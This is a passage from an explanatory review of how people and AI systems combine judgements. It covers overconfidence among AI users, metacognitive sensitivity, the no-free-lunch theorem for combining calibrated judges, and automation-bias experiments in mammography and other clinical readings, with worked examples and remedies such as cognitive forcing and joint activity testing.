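In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue that unskilled people carry a "dual burden": they make mistakes, and they lack the knowledge they would need to notice them. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence. For an operator, this would mean that low skill raises the break-even *q* and lowers the *q* the operator achieves.

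In one of four studies of humour, grammar and logic, 65 Cornell undergraduates rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter averaged the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th. Across all four studies, the bottom quarter averaged the 12th percentile and guessed the 62nd.

Some of this gap is statistical. In the joke study, self-ratings correlated only 0.39 with actual ability, and when two measures correlate imperfectly, people at the bottom of one will on average be nearer the middle of the other. Someone close to last place also has almost no room to guess too low. Kruger and Dunning acknowledge both points but reply that regression alone would produce errors of similar size at the top, which they did not find.

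That reply is incomplete, because the students as a whole placed themselves too high, at the 66th percentile on average. If self-ratings vary no more than true ranks, regression and this general optimism together would put the bottom quarter's self-rating at the 51st percentile or above. They would also produce a much smaller error at the top, so the explanation doesn't require the unskilled to be especially blind to their own ability. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a blog post, makes a related objection in its title. The error is the self-estimate minus the score, so plotting it against the score partly compares the score with itself. Larger samples have reproduced the pattern, but they would also reproduce an artefact.

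The dispute concerns people's estimates of their overall ability, whereas *q* depends on whether they can tell which particular answers are right. Kruger and Dunning also report that the poor performers were worse at distinguishing accuracy from error, and that improving their skills helped them recognise their limits. In the grammar study, the weaker students also graded other people's answers less accurately, which is close to what an operator does with a machine's answer. This is better evidence for a double burden than the famous percentiles. The burden should be lighter on tasks like Jack's mathematics exercises, where an answer can be easier to check than to find.

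### What AI users believe about their results

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and required them to consult a chatbot at least once per question. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants averaged 12.98 correct answers, compared with 9.45 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI and 13.65 for GPT-4o alone. People with AI therefore outscored people without it, which is augmentation, but did not outscore the AI alone, which synergy would have required.

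Participants thought they had got 16.50 right and that the machine alone would have got 17.74. They overestimated both scores, the machine's by more than their own. An operator who believes the machine is better has a reason to defer to it even when its answer looks doubtful.

The experiment also measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a judge's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge is more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The participants averaged 0.62. Their mean confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. For 36 of the 246 people, higher confidence either did not predict a right answer or predicted a wrong one.

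These results give the dual burden only weak support among AI users. Metacognitive sensitivity was unrelated to score. The lowest-scoring group overestimated its result by about 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by about 1.7. But when Fernandes and colleagues modelled the data, they found general overconfidence and no remaining Dunning-Kruger effect. People with more technical understanding of AI were slightly worse at judging their own results.

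The comparison group came from an earlier study, so the two samples may have differed in other ways. A second experiment with 452 people, which had its own control group and paid participants for accurate self-assessment, produced the same pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted the chatbot more than once per question, so they had little chance to notice contradictions in its answers. One possible mechanism, described in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition (2026)*, is that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially among novices.

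Overconfidence is not universal, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling (2026)*, an experiment with 704 learners, every group underestimated its score on a final test, whether or not it had used AI. The AUC was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group with AI only, and the differences between groups were not significant. However, each learner answered only about six questions, which makes individual AUCs very noisy, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of AI.

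### A partner that knows when it is wrong

Sensitivity differs from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A judge who always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the claim doesn't help anyone decide which answers to reject.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much a machine's sensitivity matters to the person using it. Each of 110 participants worked with one of five machines for 100 trials. In each trial, they watched a three-second animation of dots in four colours and judged which colour was the most common. They gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the machine's answer and confidence, and could then revise. They were shown the right answer at the end of each trial.

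| Machine's accuracy | Machine's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

A machine that was right 55% of the time helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time but gave no sign of when it was wrong. If the weaker machine's confidence perfectly indicated when it was right, the operator could follow it on the 55% of cases where it was confident and answer alone on the rest. If the operator were right on 55% of those too, the pair would score 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 80%. With the uninformative machine, the best policy would be always to follow it, which would give 66%.

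The advantage depends on the operator doing better than guessing when the machine is unsure. If the operator can only guess among the four colours in those cases, the pair scores 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 66%, no better than with the other machine. Li and Steyvers find the same limit in their mathematical model, where an operator with nothing to contribute does best to defer every time, and only the machine's accuracy matters.

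With more than two options, spotting an error can make the result worse. *Position (2026)*, a paper on AI systems that monitor themselves, points out that detecting errors may lower overall performance if nobody can replace the rejected answers with better ones. For example, an answer that is 40% likely to be right is worth keeping if the operator's alternative is right only 30% of the time.

The experiment makes real machines look more useful than they would be in practice, for two reasons. The researchers set the machines' accuracy and sensitivity, and an AUC of 0.99 is close to the maximum. Participants also learned the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust the machine's confidence. Developers don't always have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of openly available language models on a reading test, the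 more accurate ones also tended to have higher sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.84.

The operator's metacognitive sensitivity is in principle just as useful as the system's. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, paired people's image labels with those of 20 classifiers and used a statistical rule to choose the answer more likely to be right. Greater sensitivity in either partner raised joint accuracy by a similar amount. The rule relied on how accurate each partner had been at each level of confidence, which an operator seldom knows.

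Machines can also convey confidence in words. Li and Steyvers describe a 2025 study by Steyvers and other colleagues, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, in which people were better at identifying a model's right answers when its explanations communicated its confidence effectively.

### How similar the partners must be

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) examines what discussion adds when two people make a simple visual judgement. Each pair saw two very brief displays, one with a faint target, and each person chose alone which display had the target. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

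The researchers measured each person's sensitivity to the target, *s*, as how steeply their choices changed as the target became easier to see. (This differs from metacognitive sensitivity.) They then compared four models of what the partners might be sharing.

| What the partners share | Pair's predicted sensitivity | When the pair beats its better member |
|---|---|---|
| Their choices, with a coin toss for disagreements | $(s_1+s_2)/2$ | Never |
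| Their choices, and knowledge of who is usually right | $\max(s_1,s_2)$ | Never |
| Their confidence on each trial | $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | When the weaker member has more than 41% of the stronger member's sensitivity |
| The evidence and its reliability, separately | $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$ | Always |

The 41% limit comes from requiring $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ to exceed the larger sensitivity, so the smaller must be more than $\sqrt{2}-1$ times the larger. Confidence sharing fails below this limit because it mixes the strength of the evidence with its reliability. A strong impression from a poor observer carries as much weight in the joint decision as an equally strong impression from a good one, when it should carry less.

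The results fitted the confidence model. Fifteen pairs with similar abilities outperformed their better members. In another experiment, the researchers secretly added noise to one member's display on some trials, and the benefit disappeared. When the weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the stronger member alone. A third group could exchange only their choices and gained nothing, even though they were told the right answer each time. A fourth group talked freely and gained without ever learning the right answer.

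The limit depends on the observers' relative ability, so two weak observers can meet it. On a display where the stronger observer is right 75% of the time, the weaker must be right at least about 61% of the time for discussion to help. The operator at 55% and the machine at 75% would not meet the limit.

The participants in the noise experiment did not know whose view was worse, so they could not correct for it. Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists* (2010) warns that joint decisions fail when a member is incompetent and unaware of it. However, all the partners in these experiments were people, and Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether the same limit applies to other kinds of pair. In their model, sharing evidence and reliability separately always helps, and a machine that reports its past accuracy along with its confidence would come closer to doing this.

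### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, showed that using the more confident person's answer can improve accuracy without any discussion. He tested 38 people separately on a similar visual task, grouped them into 19 pairs for the analysis and took the more confident member's answer each time. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate member of each pair.

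He then analysed comparisons of line lengths and shape areas, which included many items chosen because most people get them wrong. On the items that most people got right, following the more confident member gave 85.9% accuracy, against 82.5% for the better individual. On the items that most people got wrong, it gave only 19.9%, against 26.6% for the better individual. Following the less confident member on these items gave 31.9%, more than either member achieved alone.

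If the two members' errors were independent, the more confident member was right in roughly 60% of disagreements on the ordinary items and in about a third on the misleading ones, which is worse than picking a member at random.

Koriat explains this by proposing that people sample whatever considerations come to mind and feel confident when most of them favor the same answer. Because people draw on similar considerations, confidence tracks how popular an answer is rather than how accurate it is. If two people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong, because Sydney comes to mind so easily.

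An operator can't switch to the less confident partner on misleading questions, because recognising them requires knowing that the popular answer is wrong. Following the more confident partner still helps over an ordinary mix of questions. Koriat selected the misleading questions, so his figures are weak evidence of how often they occur. His pairs also didn't include a machine. A machine with the same misconceptions as its user would presumably be just as confident that Sydney is Australia's capital, so the pair would not disagree. A machine with different misconceptions could help, but following confidence would still tend to favour the operator's wrong answer on these questions.

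### Assigning each case to one partner

One way to avoid disagreement is learning to defer, in which a program uses records of past cases to decide whether the person or the machine should answer each new one. The operator no longer has to judge who is right, so the pair can benefit from making different mistakes even if the operator is poor at telling their own correct answers from their wrong ones.

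Suppose half of all mushroom photographs are clear and half show a specimen partly hidden by undergrowth. An app judges edibility correctly in 95% of the clear photographs and 55% of the others. A picker is right in 50% of the clear photographs and 60% of the others. Overall, the app is right 75% of the time and the picker 55%. Sending the clear photographs to the app and the others to the picker gives 77.5%, which is higher than either achieves alone.

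The gain is small because the picker is only slightly better than the app, even on the hidden specimens. An advantage this small is also hard to establish, because separating 60% from 55% by two standard errors would require both partners' answers on nearly 800 hidden specimens whose true identity is known. A retrained app or a more experienced picker would make those records out of date.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that such records are necessary for a guarantee. They consider two or more judges who each state a probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. Every judge is calibrated, so the answer is yes in exactly 70% of the cases to which a judge assigns 70%. A fixed rule turns these probabilities into an answer, for instance by averaging them or following the most confident judge. The rule has no information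 about how the judges' predictions relate to each other and to the truth.

Under these conditions, any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the *least* accurate judge must always follow the same judge, except where another judge is completely certain. Any other way of combining the judgements will therefore do worse than every judge in some situations.

The table shows one such situation, built by the method of their proof, with 76 mushrooms and the probability each partner assigns to "poisonous".

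| Number of mushrooms | Picker | App | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 20% | Poisonous |
| 3 | 70% | 0% | Edible |
| 28 | 0% | 20% | Edible |
| 7 | 20% | 70% | Poisonous |
| 3 | 0% | 70% | Edible |
| 28 | 20% | 0% | Edible |

Two perfectly calibrated partners can make more errors together than either makes alone. Suppose a mushroom picker and an AI system each estimate the probability that each of 45 mushrooms is poisonous. The picker says 70% for ten mushrooms, of which seven are poisonous, and 20% for the other 35, of which seven are poisonous. The system's estimates have the same breakdown, but the two partners disagree on 14 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. If each partner calls a mushroom poisonous when its probability is above one half, each makes 10 errors alone. When they disagree, the average is 45% and the more confident partner is the one who says 20%, so both averaging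 and following the more confident partner lead to "edible". The pair therefore gets all 14 wrong.

Somebody with a record of past cases would notice that predictions of 70% from one partner and 20% from the other always meant poison. Correcting for this pattern would eliminate all of the pair's errors. The right response to a disagreement depends on what the two predictions mean together, which each partner's calibration alone doesn't show.

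Combining judgements can still succeed in particular cases, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will. Peng and colleagues note that it can work when the judges are independent, which is why a majority of independent jurors can outperform each juror, but that nobody can generally ensure that a person and a machine are independent. The theorem also measures error by the number of wrong answers. If the aim is instead to keep the squared error of the probabilities low, averaging the two partners' probabilities is always at least as good as relying on the worse partner. The proof does not obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers.

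Because of the exception for certainty, the partners can cooperate in a limited way without joint records. One partner decides by default, and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This is safe if the overriding partner is never wrong when certain. A picker who recognises a death cap beyond doubt could overrule an app on that species and leave the rest to it, even if the picker is poor at identifying mushrooms in general. But the theorem assumes calibration, and real operators may feel certain when they are wrong.

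## How wrong advice changes the operator's own error rate

An operator who has seen the machine's answer is no longer an independent check on it. Suppose a mushroom picker and an app each misjudge 40% of mushrooms, working separately and with independent errors, so that both are wrong on 16%. Now suppose the picker looks at the app's answer before deciding, and errs on 20% of the mushrooms that the app gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The picker's overall error rate falls from 40% to 36%, because the app is right more often than it is wrong. But the picker now catches only 40% of the app's errors instead of 60%, so both are wrong on 24% of mushrooms.

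Advice can therefore make an operator more accurate overall but worse at catching the machine's errors. An institution that relies on operators to catch these errors needs to know how often they do so when they can see the machine's answer.

### The sequential model

The breast-screening readers Strigini and colleagues studied were instructed to examine the films before looking at the program's marks. If readers do this, a missing mark does no harm, because they have already finished searching.

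Nobody could be sure that readers kept to this order, so Strigini and colleagues also built a model that doesn't depend on it, which they call sequential. In it the reader sees the films and the marks together, and the marks may influence any part of the judgement:

$$P(\text{person fails}) = P(\text{fails}\mid\text{machine right})\,P(\text{machine right}) + P(\text{fails}\mid\text{machine wrong})\,P(\text{machine wrong}).$$

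The equation here covers only patients with cancer. The machine fails when it leaves the signs of a cancer unmarked, and the operator fails by not calling the patient back for further tests. The equation is always true because it only splits the cases into two groups and averages them. It becomes useful when applied separately to each class of cases. Strigini and colleagues do this for an easy and a hard class, using figures that don't describe a real product but whose orders of magnitude they consider realistic.

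| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the machine is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when the machine is wrong | 18% | 90% |

Readers fail on 14.3% of the easy cases (0.93 × 14% + 0.07 × 18%) and 60.5% of the hard ones (0.59 × 40% + 0.41 × 90%). Their overall failure rate is 23.5% with the trial's mix of cases and 18.9% with the field's mix, even though the readers and the machine are the same.

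Now suppose that the designers can cut the machine's failures to a tenth, but only in one of the two classes.

| Machine | Machine's own failure rate in the field | Pair's failure rate in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Ten times fewer failures on easy cases | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Ten times fewer failures on hard cases | 6.7% | 17.1% |
| No failures at all | 0% | 16.6% |

Improving the machine on easy cases prevents more machine failures than improving it on hard cases, but it hardly helps the reader and machine together. Readers find most easy cancers without the machine's mark, so a missing mark raises their failure rate by only 4 percentage points, compared with 50 points on hard cases. A hospital that tested the two improved machines without readers would buy the one improved on easy cases, and its readers would miss more cancers than they would with the other machine.

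Even with a perfect machine, the pair would fail on 16.6% of cancers, because readers fail on 14% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones even when the marks are correct. They look at the marked feature and decide that it is harmless. Improving the machine cannot bring the failure rate any lower, because this remaining rate depends entirely on how readers respond to correct marks. The forecasts also assume that readers' responses will not change. Strigini and colleagues warn that a better machine might make readers less attentive, although screening readers may see too few missed cancers to notice the improvement.

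### What the coherence index measures

The 4 and 50 points are values of the coherence index, the operator's failure rate when the machine is wrong minus that rate when the machine is right:

$$t = P(\text{fails}\mid\text{machine wrong}) - P(\text{fails}\mid\text{machine right}).$$

It equals 1 if the operator is right exactly when the machine is, and 0 if the operator fails equally often either way. With bars for averages over all cases, the sequential model becomes

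$$P(\text{person fails}) = \overline{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{machine right})} + P(\text{machine wrong})\times\bar{t} + \operatorname{cov}\big(P(\text{machine wrong}),\,t\big).$$

For the unimproved machine in the field, the pair's failure rate is 16.6% + 10.4% × 8.6 points + 1.4 points = 18.9%. The last term, 1.4 points, is the covariance between the machine's failures and the operator's dependence on it, whereas the formula for judges who work separately uses the covariance between how hard cases are for the person and how hard they are for the machine. The covariance is positive in this example because the machine fails most often on the cases where readers most need its help. If the machine failed on 10.4% of cases in both classes, the pair would fail on 17.5% instead of 18.9%.

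The index can be high even when the machine has no influence on the person. Suppose a person and a machine each fail on 10% of the easy half of cases and 70% of the hard half, and neither sees the other's answers. When the machine fails, the case is probably hard, so the person fails 62.5% of the time. When the machine is right, the person fails 25% of the time. The index is the difference between these rates, 37.5 points. Strigini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore prefer the name "coherence index" to "importance index", an older term from reliability engineering.

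An index of zero does not prove that the machine is harmless either. Readers who no longer trust the marks and ignore them will have an index of zero, but the marks may still distract them. Measuring the machine's influence therefore also requires comparing operators who see its output with operators who judge the same cases without it.

### Cancers that the machine left unmarked

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when someone reading a scan misses a cancer that the software didn't mark. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong output, as when a forager eats a poisonous mushroom that an app labeled edible.

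Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found what look like errors of omission in breast screening. They showed 20 readers the films of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, together with a detection program's marks. They deliberately chose cases on which the program did badly. It left nine of the cancers unmarked and marked the wrong place in another 11. The readers called back only 52% of the women with cancer. Because this was so far below normal, the researchers showed the same films without the marks to 19 other readers, who called back 68%.

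| Cancers | Called back by readers with the marks | Called back by readers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Many of these cancers were hard for everyone, but the absence of marks seems to have made readers more likely to miss them. Six experienced readers reviewed the cancers afterwards, and from their ratings the researchers judged that six of the 30 were probably invisible on film. Excluding those six, readers called back 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program's output and 54% without it. For two of the cancers, none of the 20 readers with the program's output called the woman back, whereas six and four of the 19 readers without it did.

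The two groups were different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the comparison only after seeing the first results. The readers who saw the marks also called back fewer women with correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women (10% against 14%), so they may just have been more reluctant to call anyone back. If that reluctance accounts for 9 points in every row of the table, it leaves 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers unexplained, but only 4 of the 13 on wrongly marked ones.

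A newer eye-tracking experiment avoids this problem by testing the same people with and without AI prompts. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, readers also fixed their eyes on these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

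Readers can miss a cancer that the program has not marked because they look less. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers also sometimes notice a suspicious feature, see that the program has not marked it, and conclude that it is harmless. In that case the reader searched adequately, but the absence of a mark changed the diagnosis.

Taking the absence of marks as reassurance can be quite sensible. All 20 readers who saw the program's marks had taken part in an earlier trial of it, where only one or two of the roughly ten unmarked cases in a set of 60 were cancers. In the new set, nine of 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody had warned the readers, and few seem to have noticed. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting.

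Clinicians have trouble noticing what a machine misses because they see patients one at a time and may never learn of the omissions. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently, and it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes in the evaluation that Sánchez describes.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

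*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on errors of commission. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammography findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Coherence index |
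|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have missed the main difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Because the researchers planted the errors, it is less likely than with a real machine's mistakes that the radiologists erred because the same cases were hard for both. But the study compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms alone.

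*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial program and its real errors. Nine radiologists each checked the same 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, both with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the program had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm.

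Without the program, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 readings of these places. With it, they were certain in only 7, and their recommendations for a further MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certain readings to 14, which was not a statistically significant change, and the three very experienced ones stayed at 19. With only three people per group, the study is better evidence for the general direction of Dratsch's results than for the idea that experts are immune. The program also helped the inexperienced radiologists find every real aneurysm, when they had missed 31% without it.

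Some of what looks like bias may be self-protection, where the operator notices the machine's mistake but acts on it anyway. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the program for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a pair in which both the operator and the system are often wrong. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each checked three X-ray examinations of arms and hands for fractures and other abnormalities, often on a phone or home computer. The AI system was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, or 57%, and unaided participants were right about 52% of the time. Participants answered first, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the system, and then its diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence.

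Participants working alone did better on the examinations that the system got wrong than on those it got right, so they and the system tended to err on different examinations. The system's advice reduced part of this advantage. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered the students' accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4% and the qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the students gained 13.0 percentage points and the radiographers 14.7.

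These changes may not be due to the advice alone, because participants gave their unaided answers image by image but gave the last answer for a whole examination after seeing every view. The extra views should have helped whatever the system said, so the study may overstate the benefit of right advice and understate the harm of wrong advice. The coherence index largely avoids this problem if the extra views helped equally with both kinds of examination. The table shows the index for operators who had and had not seen the machine's output, alongside the figures from Alberdi and colleagues.

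| Operators | Index without the machine's output | Index with it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast-screening readers | 33 points | 42 points |
| Student radiographers | −15 points | 8 points |
| Qualified radiographers | −18 points | 1 point |

The breast-screening readers' index was already 33 points when no reader saw the program's marks, so most of it reflects cases that were hard for both the readers and the program. The system's output moved the qualified radiographers' index by 19 points, although their final index, which was close to zero, would suggest that they had ignored it. Their final errors were spread almost evenly over the system's right and wrong answers only because they had started out more accurate on the cases it got wrong.

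In a nursing experiment described in AI Frontiers, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University found a larger loss of the same kind. The most misleading predictions made participants up to 120% worse at separating emergencies from other patients. A loss of more than 100% means that participants rated emergencies lower than other patients. For example, if a nurse working alone rates emergencies 3 points higher on average than other patients, a 120% loss would leave emergencies rated 0.6 points lower.

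In follow-up analyses, Morey and colleagues found that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. This suggests that the predictions altered how participants assessed the patients, so Morey and colleagues do not attribute the errors to laziness. They also claim, citing other studies, that years of experience do not reliably predict who can recover from an AI system's mistakes. That claim is hard to reconcile with the radiology results, where experience reduced the harm in every study that compared groups. The nursing experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to settle the question.

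Wrong advice from a person may weaken an operator's check as much as wrong advice from an AI system. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

All of these experiments exposed operators to far more machine errors than they would meet in practice. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in the main test wrong. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, the program failed on two thirds of the cancers, although an earlier evaluation had found that it detected about 90%. Nobody's health depended on the answers. Dratsch's system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists reacted to what they believed was an AI product.

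Researchers have good reason to inflate the error rate in a test, because missed cancers are rare in ordinary screening. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so if a program misses 10% of cancers, a study would need at least 20,000 women to include 20 missed ones. Analysts can use the sequential model to estimate clinical performance from such a test. The test supplies the operator's failure rate under right and wrong advice in each class of cases, and the analyst weights those rates by how often each combination of advice and case class occurs in the clinic.

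Suppose readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points for cancers the machine fails to mark, as in the eye-tracking experiment. If the machine misses 10% of cancers, this lowers overall detection by 3.2 points, and its correct marks must raise detection of the other cancers by 3.6 points to make up for the loss. If it misses 40%, they must raise it by about 21 points. Automation bias is therefore much more likely to outweigh the benefits when the machine misses many cancers.

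The reweighting assumes that operators react to a rare error as they do to a common one, which may not be true. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, participants' trust in the system fell from about 4 to 3.3 on a five-point scale after only three examinations, presumably because its mistakes were easy to notice. Operators have little reason to doubt a machine that seldom fails, so each of its errors could do more damage than the same error in a laboratory, though there are fewer of them.

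Evidence from real screening is encouraging when the AI is accurate. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two human readers. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial compared whole procedures, so it doesn't show whether readers became worse at finding the cancers that the AI missed, but any such loss was too small to cancel the gain in detection.

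The operator's unaided error rate may also change over time, which a single-session experiment cannot detect. After four Polish centres began using AI in colonoscopy, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced. Sánchez treats this as only an early signal, because the study had no control group and different patients or seasonal changes could explain the drop.

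### Judging first and slowing down

Asking operators to judge before they see the machine's answer does not fully protect them from its errors. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to study the films as usual before turning to the marks, but readers with marks still missed more cancers than those without them. Rainey and colleagues enforced the order by collecting an answer before showing any feedback, and wrong advice still lowered accuracy. Enforcing this order ensures that the operator searches the image without help, but the operator can still give up a right answer after seeing the advice.

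None of these experiments tested the effect of order by showing the same advice to one group before they judged and to another group afterwards. Everyone in the aneurysm study, for example, was told to look at the program's marks first. But recording the operator's answer before they see the advice is useful even if it doesn't help them resist wrong advice. That first answer is independent of the machine even if the final one isn't, so an institution can use it to measure how much the operator's and the machine's errors overlap, or to send every initial disagreement to another person.

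Cognitive forcing goes further by making the operator deliberate, for instance by delaying the machine's suggestion or slowing down the decision. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) cites earlier studies in which such measures significantly reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations. This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, but people who become more suspicious of wrong advice may also reject more correct advice.

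Suppose that forcing lowers an operator's failure rate under wrong advice from 70% to 50% but raises it under right advice from 20% to 30%. If the machine is wrong 40% of the time, the pair's failure rate falls from 40% to 38%. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, the pair's failure rate rises from 30% to 34%. Under these assumptions, forcing lowers the pair's failure rate only when the machine is wrong more than a third of the time.

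### Explanations, confidence and training

Cao and colleagues report that in earlier studies, explanations meant to let operators check the machine's reasoning did not reduce inappropriate reliance and sometimes increased reliance on wrong recommendations. In the nursing experiment, wrong predictions still misled participants when the annotations didn't support them. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". On examinations that contained an abnormality, the radiographers' average accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmaps.

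Sánchez points out that many explanations of this kind are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Such an explanation can sound convincing without helping anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sánchez suggests that a mark on a scan is more useful because the reader can quickly inspect the marked place, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is only a hypothesis, and the advantage does not extend to cancers that the machine leaves unmarked.

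A system's stated confidence might help operators more if they can interpret it. Cao and colleagues asked laypeople to judge 15 photographs of skin marks, three of which showed cancer. Participants answered first and then saw the verdict of a system that was right on 12 of them. Adjusting the system's confidence to match its real accuracy had no significant benefit when participants saw it as a probability. Presenting it as a frequency, such as nine out of ten similar cases, helped them adjust their reliance. Participants also preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer, so their willingness to follow the system depended on their first answer. The system missed only one cancer, which is too few to show how laypeople respond when a system wrongly rules cancer out.

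Training has not eliminated the problem either. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked on six written cases with a language model available. For one group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the group with unmodified advice. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

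Dratsch has suggested making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But in the aneurysm study, legal responsibility made two radiologists inclined to follow up findings they doubted, so accountability would have to cover unnecessary follow-ups as well as missed disease.

### Testing the pair with bad output

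Morey, Rayo and Woods propose joint activity testing as a way to find out in advance how much harm a machine's errors will do. People work with the machine on a range of challenging cases, chosen so that its output is sometimes good, sometimes mediocre and sometimes badly wrong. The testers report results separately for each level of output quality, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Participants also do cases without the machine, a comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacked.

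Such a test can show which errors operators fail to catch, so designers know where to improve the machine or withhold its advice, but it doesn't make anyone better at catching errors. Morey and colleagues warn against simply patching each failure that appears, since no test covers every situation and a patch can create new weaknesses. They concede that the method is slow and expensive and takes considerable expertise, and most of their earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

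Test size matters because the most important figure is often the failure rate in one narrow class of cases when the advice is wrong. If 20 operators each see two hard cases with wrong output, the test yields 40 decisions, and an observed failure rate of 50% would have a margin of error of at least 15 points either way. A test that size could detect a large drop like the one on unmarked cancers, but it could not distinguish the 9.6-point loss among student radiographers from no loss.

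## When the operator counts the same evidence twice

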